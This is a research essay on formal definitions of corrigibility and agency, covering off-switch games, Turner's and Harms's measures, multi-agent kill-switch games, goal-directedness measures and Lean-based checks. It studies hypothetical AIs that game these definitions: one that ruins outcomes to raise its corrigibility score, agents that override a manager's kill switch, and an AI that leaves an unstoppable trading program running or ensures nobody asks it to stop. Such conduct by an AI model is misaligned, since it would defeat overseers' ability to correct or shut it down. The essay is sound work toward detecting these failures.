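Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the robot's values correct and the human rational, but let each see something the other cannot. A human wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI writes code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

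| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. Under the best plan, which has an average payoff of 7/4, the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer from a question that the code is modern, and so knows to refuse on version 1.0.

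Giving the human more information can make the AI ask less often. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the human sees only the first digit, the best plan is for the AI to always ask, and this plan is worth 1. If the human sees the whole number, the best plan is worth 4/3, and the AI runs one type of code without asking.

It is unclear whether this AI is incorrigible. By definition it acts for the human's benefit, so Garber and colleagues ask why anyone should mind, and they answer that the payoffs may leave out some of what the human cares about. Another problem is that the model has a single option for acting without permission, which covers both an assistant that runs a routine command and one that disables its off switch. Most people would call the first assistant corrigible as long as it stopped when told to. Because the model treats the two the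 same way, it doesn't settle whether an AI with private information would resist shutdown or only ask fewer questions.

### Turner's measure

Alex Turner tried to measure correction directly, by how much a human can change what the AI will do later. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, a post from 2021, gives the formula

$$\max_{p(\Pi^{\text{human}})} I\left(\pi^{H}_t;\ \pi^{AI}_n \mid s_t, \pi^{AI}_t\right).$$

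Here $\pi^H_t$ is the human's policy now, $\pi^{AI}_n$ is the AI's policy at a later time $n$, and $s_t$ is the current state. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one policy provides about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies a human could follow. The measure is 3 bits if the human can reliably install any one of eight policies and no others, and 0 bits if the AI disables the human first.

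Turner listed some awkward cases in the post. An AI scores highly if it kills the human just before changing its policy as the human asked. It may also score highly if it adopts the opposite of every policy the human specifies, since opposites carry just as much information.

Readers then looked for ways to maximize the score. One noticed that the formula counts policies that no human would ever follow, so an AI could score well by offering complete control to anyone willing to enter its "eternal torture chamber" first. Another imagined $10^{30}$ good policies and $10^{50}$ bad ones. A free choice among the good policies is worth about 100 bits and among the bad ones about 166, so an AI that allows only the bad policies scores higher. Turner had already warned that a smart AI could not safely optimize the measure. He replied that it was meant to capture only a "shard" of corrigibility, and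 edited the post to make this clearer.

### Harms's measure

Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers introduced corrigibility. In 2024 he argued that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. Informally, he thinks of a corrigible agent as one that empowers its principal, the person it serves, to fix its flaws. His formal version starts with a measure of the principal's power in an environment $x$, which includes the AI:

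$$\text{power}(x) = \mathop{E}_{\substack{v,\,v' \sim Q\\ a \sim P(A\mid x,v)\\ d \sim P(D\mid x,v',a)}}[v(d)] \;-\; \mathop{E}_{\substack{v,\,v' \sim Q\\ a' \sim P(A\mid x,v')\\ d' \sim P(D\mid x,v',a')}}[v(d')].$$

$Q$ is a fixed distribution over the values a person might have, weighted towards simple ones, and $v$ and $v'$ are independent draws from it. In the left-hand term, the principal's action $a$ expresses $v$, but everything else about them, such as their body language, reflects $v'$. The term is high if the outcome $d$ depends on what the principal does, even when other clues suggest different values. In the right-hand term, the action and the other clues both reflect $v'$, while $v$ still scores the outcome. Harms subtracted this term as a baseline, so that a powerless person would have a power of 0.

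The AI's empowerment of the principal is their expected power under its policy $\pi$ minus their expected power under $\pi_0$, the policy of doing nothing. To discourage brainwashing, Harms multiplied this by a similarity factor, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the AI changes the values the principal is likely to have:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\, P(V\mid\pi_0)\big).$$

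He tested the idea of power with the example of a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favorite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The baseline is 13.3, the average value to her of a meal picked at random from the three.

| Her servants | Average value of her meals | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time, otherwise one of the other foods | 44.5 | About 31 |
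| Always bring what she orders | 70 | About 57 |
| Ignore her orders, read her body language and bring her favorite | 80 | 0 |

The verdicts are good. Alice eats best with the mind-reading servants but has no control over them, which a measure of satisfaction would not have shown. Harms also tried the shutdown problem and counted it as a partial success. The AI preserved the human's ability to give an order, and it shut down when told to, but it did no useful work beforehand. A version that averaged over many time steps did worse, because an early order to make paperclips would always keep some influence, however often the principal changed their mind.

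Harms called his formalism for corrigibility "assuredly wrong". He noted that the similarity factor would discourage an AI from even talking about the history of philosophy, in case this changed the principal's values. He also wrote that an AI could raise its score by making the subtracted term worse, and that he wasn't sure how much to worry about this.

About a year later he found out, while working through a toy problem at another forum member's request. Suppose the AI can read the principal's action and their other clues, and can bring about any outcome it likes. It could then adopt the rule of doing what the action indicates if the action and the clues disagree, and ruining everything if they agree.

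A small example shows why the rule is beneficial. Suppose there are ten equally likely sets of values, and each assigns 100 to its own favorite outcome and 0 to the other nine favorites. All ten assign −100 to an eleventh outcome, ruin.

| | Left-hand term | Baseline | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| AI that ruins everything when action and clues agree | 80 | −100 | 180 |

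In the left-hand term, the action and the clues come from separate draws, so they agree only one time in ten and the destructive AI loses little. In the baseline they always agree, so ruin always follows, and subtracting −100 adds 100 to the score. The similarity factor does not prevent this, because the AI can do it without changing anyone's values. Real people's actions usually match their values, so with real people, ruin would usually follow.

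Alice's servants could not have revealed the flaw, because none of them compared her orders with her body language and acted on the result. Some were clumsy and some ignored her orders. A search for the highest-scoring servant would have had to include one who made that comparison and acted on it.

Harms added warnings to his original posts and discarded the formula but kept the broader strategy. He wrote that none of the researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed the problem, but that few had scrutinized the mathematics and, as far as he knew, nobody else at MIRI had vetted it seriously.

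### Corrigible alone, incorrigible together

All these cases involve a single AI. Agrawal and colleagues add a second. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign, overriding the manager's kill switch, or wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, the result is 40% of what campaign 1 would earn alone plus 60% of what campaign 2 would. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with $\sigma$ and $\beta$ equal to 1. The payoffs they expect, with agent 1's first, are:

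| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is off. Both agents meet this definition, since with the other off, each expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. But the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither agent gains by deviating alone, is for both to launch. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to do harm. Both agents expect less from this equilibrium than from both waiting.

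Individual corrigibility carries over to the pair if the joint result is the sum of the two separate results. If the joint result differs even slightly from that sum, corrigibility can fail to carry over. For example, suppose running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15. When the other agent acts, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign faces an effective 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so it stops waiting.

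Agrawal and colleagues conclude that corrigibility is not compositional. I would say instead that neither agent was corrigible in the informal sense to begin with.

The definition is applied to each agent only while the other is off, so it does not detect an agent that overrides its manager as soon as another agent might act. Such an agent does not tolerate correction. Agents that wait regardless of what the others do would also wait as a group, but a preference for waiting that depends on circumstances does not carry over to the group.

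That is still a discovery, and it matters to developers who test systems one at a time and then deploy them together, because each advertising agent would pass a test on its own.

The definition of group corrigibility also has problems. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and no agent prefers another option to waiting in any equilibrium. It is incorrigible if any agent prefers not to wait in some equilibrium. Some of the games have no equilibrium of the kind the definition uses, so their groups are neither corrigible nor incorrigible. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two nations whose AI systems each get 6 if both wait during a cyber crisis and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the definition classifies the pair as incorrigible even though the model does not determine which outcome they would reach.

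### Three responses to a failed case

Mathematicians have long experience of counterexamples that might be the definition's fault. The philosopher Imre Lakatos classified their responses in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), using Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

$$V - E + F = 2,$$

where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Among the exceptions that *Grappling with Monsters* lists is a cube with a hole through it, like a picture frame, for which the total is 0.

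One response, which Lakatos called monster-barring, is to deny that the frame is a proper polyhedron. Another is to restrict the formula to solids for which it holds. A third is to distinguish solids by their number of holes. The total for a solid with $h$ holes and no ring-shaped faces is $2 - 2h$, so the frame becomes an example of a more general theorem. In the last step of Lakatos's own method, as quoted in *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009), counterexamples become new examples and open up new fields of inquiry.

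When a definition of corrigibility fails a case, people can similarly reject the verdict, change the definition or split the notion.

It is reasonable to reject the verdict on a test case for reasons independent of the definition being tested. Anyone could have said that the toddler is not an overseer before reading about the off-switch game. Nobody has a comparable reason for calling Harms's destructive AI corrigible. Excluding a counterexample is also riskier here than in geometry. Euler's formula stays true of the remaining solids, but an optimizer can still find a dangerous agent that was left out of the test cases.

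Changing the definition can fix one case and break another. Harms considered deleting the subtracted term, which would correctly rank the obedient AI (100) above the destructive one (80) in the example with ten sets of values. But he saw that if the principal's words were ambiguous, the AI would then have a reason to serve whatever values are most common in $Q$, and since power is useful for most values, it might accumulate power until the ambiguity was resolved. He also tried adding another layer of hypothetical values, which kept the minus sign and complicated the formula.

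Splitting the notion works when people have conflicting intuitions about a case. In the file-deletion game, we need separate words for asking before acting and stopping when told. For the advertising agents, we need to distinguish waiting when alone from waiting regardless of what others do. Turner makes this kind of split with the qualified name "policy-modification corrigibility". The drawback is that a proof about one part no longer supports claims about the whole, so someone has to check that the remaining parts are also defined.

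### Fitting a definition to its cases

Passing all the known cases is, by itself, weak evidence that a definition of corrigibility matches the informal meaning, because an author who repairs the definition after every failure will eventually have one that passes. A definition that simply listed the agents judged corrigible would classify every known case correctly, but it would be useless for any other agent.

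Real repairs can have the same fault, though less blatantly. Someone could respond to the coin toss by penalizing agents that build arms to press their own buttons, but the agent could then pay a passer-by to press the button. A repair is more convincing if it removes the reason for the behavior and also corrects verdicts on cases its author didn't have in mind.

Machine learning researchers routinely hold back some of their data for testing, and the same precaution would work here. One person could collect cases and verdicts from people who haven't seen the definition, show the author half of them, and test the finished definition on the rest. Once a held-back case has prompted a revision, it is no longer independent evidence. The cases should also differ in kind, because twenty stories about a button and a wire would not have exposed the flaw in Harms's formula.

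A reader of Harms's retraction suggested also using failed definitions as published exercises. Each exercise would include the formalism, the reasons it seemed promising, and a warning that it is dangerously broken, but not the flaw itself. Since the organizers would know the flaw, they could count how many readers found it, and so learn how much it means when careful readers find nothing wrong with a new definition.

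## Definitions of agency tested on rocks, thermostats and embedded systems

Any definition of corrigibility that mentions successors or subagents also needs a definition of agency. Known cases can test that definition too, although people agree on fewer of them. A person is an agent. A rock is not, even if it happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, and neither is a bottle cap, however reliably it keeps the water in. Other common test cases are disputed:

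- A thermostat keeps a room near a target temperature, but somebody else chose the target.
- A bacterium swims towards food, but it has no brain.
- A chess program plans many moves ahead, but only on a chessboard.
- A company pursues profit, but only through people who are agents themselves.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) gives a reason to distinguish the bacterium from the thermostat. A living system generates its own most basic goal, which is to stay alive, whereas an outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal. The paper reserves agency in the strong sense for systems that also adjust to events that have not happened yet.

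An adequate definition of agency must classify a person as an agent, and a rock and a bottle cap as non-agents. It may classify disputed cases either way, as Carnap's view of explication allows.

### Measuring goals by prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It takes four steps to calculate:

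1. Choose which variables count as the system's decisions, and a utility function $U$ that it might be pursuing.
2. For each expected utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. These policies, $\Pi_U$, represent pursuit of $U$ at every level of competence, with no further assumptions.
3. Pick the policy in $\Pi_U$ that best predicts the system's actual policy $\pi$.
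4. Subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} E_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big],$$

where $D$ runs over the decisions, $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the system observes before deciding, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The logarithms are natural ones.

Consider a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. It sees the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. Let $U$ be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The policies in $\Pi_U$ all have the form

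$$P(\text{towards}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more determined mouse and $\beta = 0$ means a random one. The best prediction for this mouse is 80%, so

$$\mathrm{MEG} = 0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 - \log\tfrac12 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 (log 2), the maximum possible score for a single choice between two options.

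MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties that serve as sanity checks. First, adding a constant to $U$, or multiplying it by any number except 0, leaves MEG unchanged. Second, MEG is never negative, and it is 0 for a random policy and at its maximum for a policy that is uniquely best for $U$. Third, MEG is 0 if the decisions cannot influence $U$. Because multiplying $U$ by a negative number leaves MEG unchanged, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest a minus sign for policies that do worse than chance.

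The lemmas don't cover the known cases, so we have to calculate their scores. Suppose a room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and a thermostat always switches the heater correctly. This case is equivalent to the perfect mouse, so the thermostat also scores 0.69. A bacterium that heads towards food 60% of the time scores only 0.02 on one such choice.

The bottle cap's score depends on which options we list for it, and the formula doesn't determine which list is right. If blocking the water is its only option, its score is log 1, or 0. But if we add "let the water through" as a second option, the cap always takes the option that is best for keeping the water in, and it scores 0.69.

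MEG also adds up over decisions. A chess program that finds the only best move 40 times, from 30 options each time, scores 136, while a thermostat that has made 200 correct decisions scores 139. This fits MacDermott and colleagues' interpretation of MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random, since a longer record can hold more evidence. But the total is therefore not a measure of how much of an agent something is.

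### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first remove the cheese from the mouse example. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. The same is true if we replace the mouse with a stone that cannot move, or the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

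MEG is 0 in all three cases. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the lemma about influence may cover the stone, but doubt whether it covers the black hole, since the mouse's choices still lead to different states. However, its proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility, which is also true of the black hole. They also object that where 0 is the highest possible score, all behaviors are equally goal-directed. That is correct, but they are only as goal-directed as random behavior, which seems right for a goal that no behavior can affect. The bottle cap is a more serious problem for MEG than any of these examples.

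A related worry is that a system may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a remedy by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who estimate a system's capabilities and then compare its behavior with the best it could do with them.

Their objection about granularity is stronger. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or only to stop being hungry, and whether legal ownership of the cheese would count. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) responds to the general worry that goals are a matter of interpretation by arguing that MEG makes the interpretation explicit, because the measure is relative to candidate objectives. This is a good reply as far as it goes. MEG isn't meant to find a single correct goal, and a researcher who wants to separate "cheese" from "yellow things" can add a yellow sponge to the grid, but only after thinking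 of that alternative.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world by enlarging the region that counted as the goal and taking the best policy for each size. MEG with respect to the true goal fell from 37.8 for the smallest region to 18.9 for the largest, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. When they used an algorithm to find the utility function that best predicted each policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the true one explained them better.

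Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. Each mouse's best move then depends on how the other reasons, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. We can avoid much of this calculation by treating the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the first one's environment. That works once both mice's policies have stopped changing, but it leaves out how the second mouse would change its policy in response to the first.

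*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) calls it circular to infer agency from outward behavior alone, because behavior then becomes the marker of agency. Researchers might look inside the system instead, but Rajcic and Søgaard have two objections. Different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, and a goal can lie partly outside the system, as when an astronaut heading for the Evening Star doesn't know that it is Venus. To test the first point, they trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks. Another classifier, trained to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned, did no better than chance.

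Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, accept that behavior is not enough and combine behavioral tests with analysis of the model's internal signals. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. From the model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it runs, they decoded a rough map showing the positions of the agent and the goal. Internal evidence about goals can therefore exist even though raw weights did not reveal it in the earlier test. They studied only one model on one kind of task, so their results do not show whether this evidence would look similar in other systems.

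The two sides disagree less than the critique's title suggests, since both treat MEG results as dependent on how we model the system. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to the measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong variables.

### Would it adapt?

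The bottle cap scores well on MEG because the formula depends only on what a system does, not on what it would do if things were different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Companies meet this definition because they would set other prices if customers became less sensitive to price, while the rock in the pipe does not, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

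Their mouse stands on ice, so it goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and going left with probability 0.3. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, the two numbers swap. A mouse that learns of the change will swap its choice too, and that makes it an agent.

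The same method distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the right agents, decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to such changes.

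A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They say the same about most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy is frozen and won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different one.

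| Case | MEG | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | 0 or the maximum, depending on the list of options | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | Maximum | Not an agent, except together with its designers |
| Bacterium | Low per choice if it often goes the wrong way | Probably not an agent by itself, though evolution adapts its descendants |
| Chess program | High if it plays well | An agent if it reads the rules and searches for moves, but not if it is a frozen network |
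| Company | High if profit predicts its decisions | An agent |

We applied the definition ourselves for the bacterium and chess program entries. Counting the creation process helps less than it seems to, because a bottle cap's manufacturer would also have changed the cap's design if the bottle had been wider. By that reasoning, the cap and its manufacturer together form an agent, but only because the manufacturer is already one.

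The definition also depends on the system being aware of the change. A person can read about it and the mouse can learn by trial and error, but it is unclear what informing a thermostat would mean. If rewiring it counts as informing it, the thermostat adapts after all. If informing a system means changing it in whatever way lets it pursue its goal, the definition assumes what it was meant to explain. Tugby, in *The property of goal‐directedness*, warns that it is difficult to avoid counterexamples, circularity and triviality when defining goal-directedness by what a system would do.

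MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, further object that its algorithm needs someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, meaning the settings that fix how other variables behave, such as the slipperiness of the ice. The algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example with those labels but none in essentially the same model without them. MacDermott and colleagues also call the method theoretical. Everitt, who worked on both papers, commented under zac_kenton's post about *Discovering Agents* that the paper's main value is conceptual clarification and that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant. Conceptual clarification seems the right standard for validation, since a definition can be adequate even if it is hard to compute.

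The causal definition does have a clear advantage in one case, which compares a rock that moves exactly when pushed with an assistant who moves exactly when asked. No choice of utility function separates the two, because their models are identical except for the names of the variables. If pushes and requests each come half the time, both score 0.69 with a utility function that rewards moving exactly on cue, and both score 0 with one that rewards only the final position. The causal definition separates them because the assistant would adapt if moving came to require a step to the left instead of the right, and the rock would not.

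### Four choices before any verdict

The results so far have depended on which options, variables and goals we put into the model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from an account on which a system has agency if it has four properties, and argue that each one requires a prior choice:

1. **A boundary.** An agent is separate from its surroundings, but there are often several places to draw the line. A person with a stick can be an agent holding a tool, or the stick can be part of the agent.
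2. **Being the source of its actions.** A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. Deciding which is which requires a causal model, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the variables in it.
3. **A goal.** Every system behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a principle such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction.
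4. **Adaptation.** An agent adjusts its outputs to its inputs. A policy that gives different responses to different situations is adaptive in one sense, but it is also a fixed rule that never changes.

They call the four choices together a reference frame and conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

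The second premise is easy to confirm. Kenton and colleagues note that if we leave a utility out of the model, the variables that directly affect that utility will look like goals. If the model omits the cheese, for example, the mouse seems to want a particular square for its own sake.

This conclusion is limited, because the four properties can each vary with the frame while the verdict on agency stays the same. A rock might have a goal only in frames that allow silly goals, and be the source of its actions only in frames that omit gravity. If no sensible frame does both, the rock is not an agent in any of them. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that someone has to choose one. A car's speed also depends on a reference frame, but police can measure it because everyone agrees to measure it relative to the road.

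### Validating a definition with its frame

If Abel and colleagues are right, the question "is this definition of agency adequate?" is incomplete. We can complete it by making the frame an explicit part of the definition and checking the two together. A specification in Lean could begin like this, with `Frame`, `System`, `Reasonable` and the two examples defined elsewhere:

```lean
def AgentIn (F : Frame) (s : System) : Prop := sorry

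theorem person_always (F : Frame) :
    Reasonable F → AgentIn F person := sorry

theorem cap_never (F : Frame) :
    Reasonable F → ¬ AgentIn F bottleCap := sorry
```

A definition should classify the cases people agree on the same way in every reasonable frame. Its classification of the thermostat may vary between frames, but then the definition should let us identify which choice causes the difference, such as whether to include the designers. We also have to show that at least one frame is reasonable, since otherwise both theorems would be vacuous.

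Much now depends on how we define `Reasonable`. For MEG, we might require every listed option to be something the system would do in some situation. This fixes the bottle cap, which then has one option and a score of 0. It doesn't fix the rock that rolls when pushed, because that rock does behave in two ways. We could exclude the push from the utility function, but the same rule would give the obedient assistant a score of 0. MacDermott and colleagues say that when a system takes its goals from instructions, the utility function has to include those instructions.

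Researchers should therefore choose the frame before seeing the results, and for reasons that don't depend on the particular case. Otherwise they could defend any definition by rejecting as unreasonable every frame in which it fails. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle, which would bring us back to Dennett's idea.

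### Finding the agent in its world

MEG and the causal definition both start from a list of variables, some of which belong to the candidate agent. An embedded agent is made of the same parts as its environment and doesn't come with such a list, so a definition has to either find the boundary between the two or assume one.

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) seeks a definition of agents within simple universes that have the same laws everywhere, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to their neighbors. A glider is a small pattern of cells that travels across this grid. The usual model of an agent assigns it a fixed set of variables, but a glider occupies different cells at different times, so no fixed set of cells is the glider. We could look for patterns at each moment and match them up over time, but this becomes ambiguous when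 two gliders collide and one comes out, since it could be either of them or a new one.

Biehl therefore looks at patterns that extend through both space and time, and asks that every part make every other part more probable. For a pattern $x$ with parts $x_1, \dots, x_k$, he calculates

$$\log \frac{P(x)}{P(x_1)\,P(x_2)\cdots P(x_k)}$$

for every way of dividing it, and takes the lowest value. Suppose that two parts each have probability 1/10 and occur together with probability 1/20. The value is log 5, which is positive, so they form an entity. If we add a third part that has nothing to do with them, splitting it off gives log 1, or 0, and the larger pattern does not qualify.

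This method finds entities, which are not necessarily agents. Biehl notes that soap bubbles have the property too. He defines perception and action for entities but leaves the pursuit of goals for others to define. The calculation is infeasible for large systems without approximations. Someone could apply MEG to the entities this method finds, but would still have to decide which features of a pattern count as its decisions.

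It is easier to assume where an agent's boundary lies, but the assumption can be wrong. The algorithm of Kenton and colleagues groups decisions into agents by the utility they serve. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, the human and the robot have the same utility, so the algorithm merges them into one agent. Kenton and colleagues report this as a failure and explain that the case violates one of their five assumptions. If a definition of corrigibility required that no agent manipulate another, the robot would satisfy it automatically, because the model would contain no other agent.

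### From "agent" to "corrigible"

Such an error can also affect Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability. Their variable $S$ is 0 only when the AI and any subagents have shut down, but they don't define "subagent".

Suppose an AI trains a trading program and sets it running in such a way that nobody can stop it. The AI does nothing else, and shuts itself down whenever someone asks. The program is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 to the human. Now let "agent" mean a system that would itself adapt if its actions had different effects. The trading program is a frozen policy, so it is not an agent and therefore not a subagent. The AI then meets all three conditions:

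- It is obedient, because $S = 0$ as soon as the AI itself has stopped.
- It is cautious, because the expected utility after a shutdown is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is not negative.
- It ensures vigilance, because the program does the same thing whether or not the AI is running. The human is never worse off than after a shutdown, and so never needs to request one.

Lean would accept a proof that this AI is shutdown instructable, and every theorem about shutdown instructability would apply to it. But half the time, the program does harm that nobody can stop. If we count the program as a subagent, the AI is not obedient, since a request no longer leads to $S = 0$.

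A broader definition of agency makes the opposite mistake and counts too many things as agents. If a subagent is anything with a MEG score above some threshold, the trading program qualifies when profit predicts its trades well, but so does a thermostat that the AI has installed in the office. The AI would then count as disobedient unless it turned off the heating when asked to shut down. Raising the threshold only delays the problem, because the thermostat's score grows with every correct decision.

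| What keeps running after a request | Sensible verdict on the AI | With the causal definition | With a MEG threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trading program nobody can stop | Disobedient | Obedient | Disobedient |
| An ordinary thermostat | Obedient | Obedient | Disobedient |

Including the creation process in the causal definition doesn't help, since it brings in the thermostat along with the trading program.

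The two cases differ because people can switch off the thermostat. Carey and Everitt's definition might therefore work better if, instead of referring to a "subagent", it required that people be able to stop everything the AI has set running. The definition would then not depend on whether a thermostat is an agent. It would still have to specify what counts as something the AI has set running, which requires distinguishing what the AI does from everything else that happens in the world.

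## Round-trip informalization and automated judges of faithfulness

The trading program is easy to overlook, because people who read the word "subagent" tend to assume that it covers the program even if the formal definition excludes it. Round-trip informalization can catch mistakes of this kind. Somebody who doesn't know what the author wanted translates the formal definition back into plain language, and the author compares the result with the original intention. The procedure has four steps and an optional fifth:

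1. Unfold the definition by replacing each term with its own definition, until only terms that people already trust remain.
2. Replace suggestive names, such as `Subagent` or `Corrigible`, with neutral ones, such as `P` or `Q`.
3. Give the result to a reader, human or AI, who has not seen the original, and ask for a restatement in plain language.
4. Compare the restatement with the intention.
5. Optionally, have someone formalize the restatement, and try to prove the new definition equivalent to the old one.

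Nayebi's definition of corrigibility shows how this could help. One of its five scores is called "switch access", and a reader who knows the name would probably report that the agent keeps its off-switch working. A reader who sees only the formula would report that the agent loses points for any change in a certain probability, up or down. The author could then notice that the score penalizes repairing a broken switch.

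### Two kinds of obedience

Carey and Everitt's two kinds of obedience show how the procedure can fail. Obedience concerns what the AI would do if a request came, while obedience on distribution covers only the requests that people actually make. Leaving out probabilities, we can write them in Lean like this:

```lean
def Obedient {World : Type} (stops : World → Bool → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ w, stops w true = true

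def ObedientOnDistribution {World : Type} (asks : World → Bool)
    (stops : World → Bool → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ w, asks w = true → stops w (asks w) = true
```

Each `w` is one way events could go under the AI's policy. `asks w` records whether the human requests shutdown, and `stops w b` records whether the AI would shut down if we set the request to `b`.

In everyday English, "the AI shuts down when asked" would be a fair summary of both definitions. But an AI that makes sure nobody asks, and would keep running if anyone did, satisfies only the second.

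Suppose the author wanted obedience but wrote obedience on distribution by mistake. Comparing the restatement with the intention would not reveal the mistake, because the author would have described the intention in the same words. Formalizing the restatement again may be worse. "When asked" sounds like a condition on what actually happens, so a second reader could easily formalize it as obedience on distribution. Lean would then prove the two versions equivalent, and the wrong definition would pass. Had the author written the right definition, it would have failed because it didn't match the second reader's version.

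Neutral names help to some extent. If `f` replaces `asks` and `g` replaces `stops`, the first definition translates back to "for every x, g returns true if its second input is true". The second translates back to "for every x at which f returns true, g returns true for x and f(x)". The two sentences are visibly different, and a careful reader might add that the second holds automatically if f never returns true. But the author has to put the names back to compare either sentence with the intention, and "in every case where the human asks, the AI stops" soon becomes "the AI stops when asked".

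It is better to ask for the strangest thing that satisfies the definition, because a summary can omit such a case. For the second definition, an obvious answer is an f and a g that both always return false. With the names restored, this is an AI that nobody asks to stop and that would not stop if asked.

### How errors survive the trip

Translators between ordinary languages have the same problem. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking farm machinery manuals, recounts early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back into English perfectly. It also describes a study of 52 users in which seeing a back-translation made people more confident in their translations but did not improve the translations. In another study, back-translation did help physicians, catching a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did.

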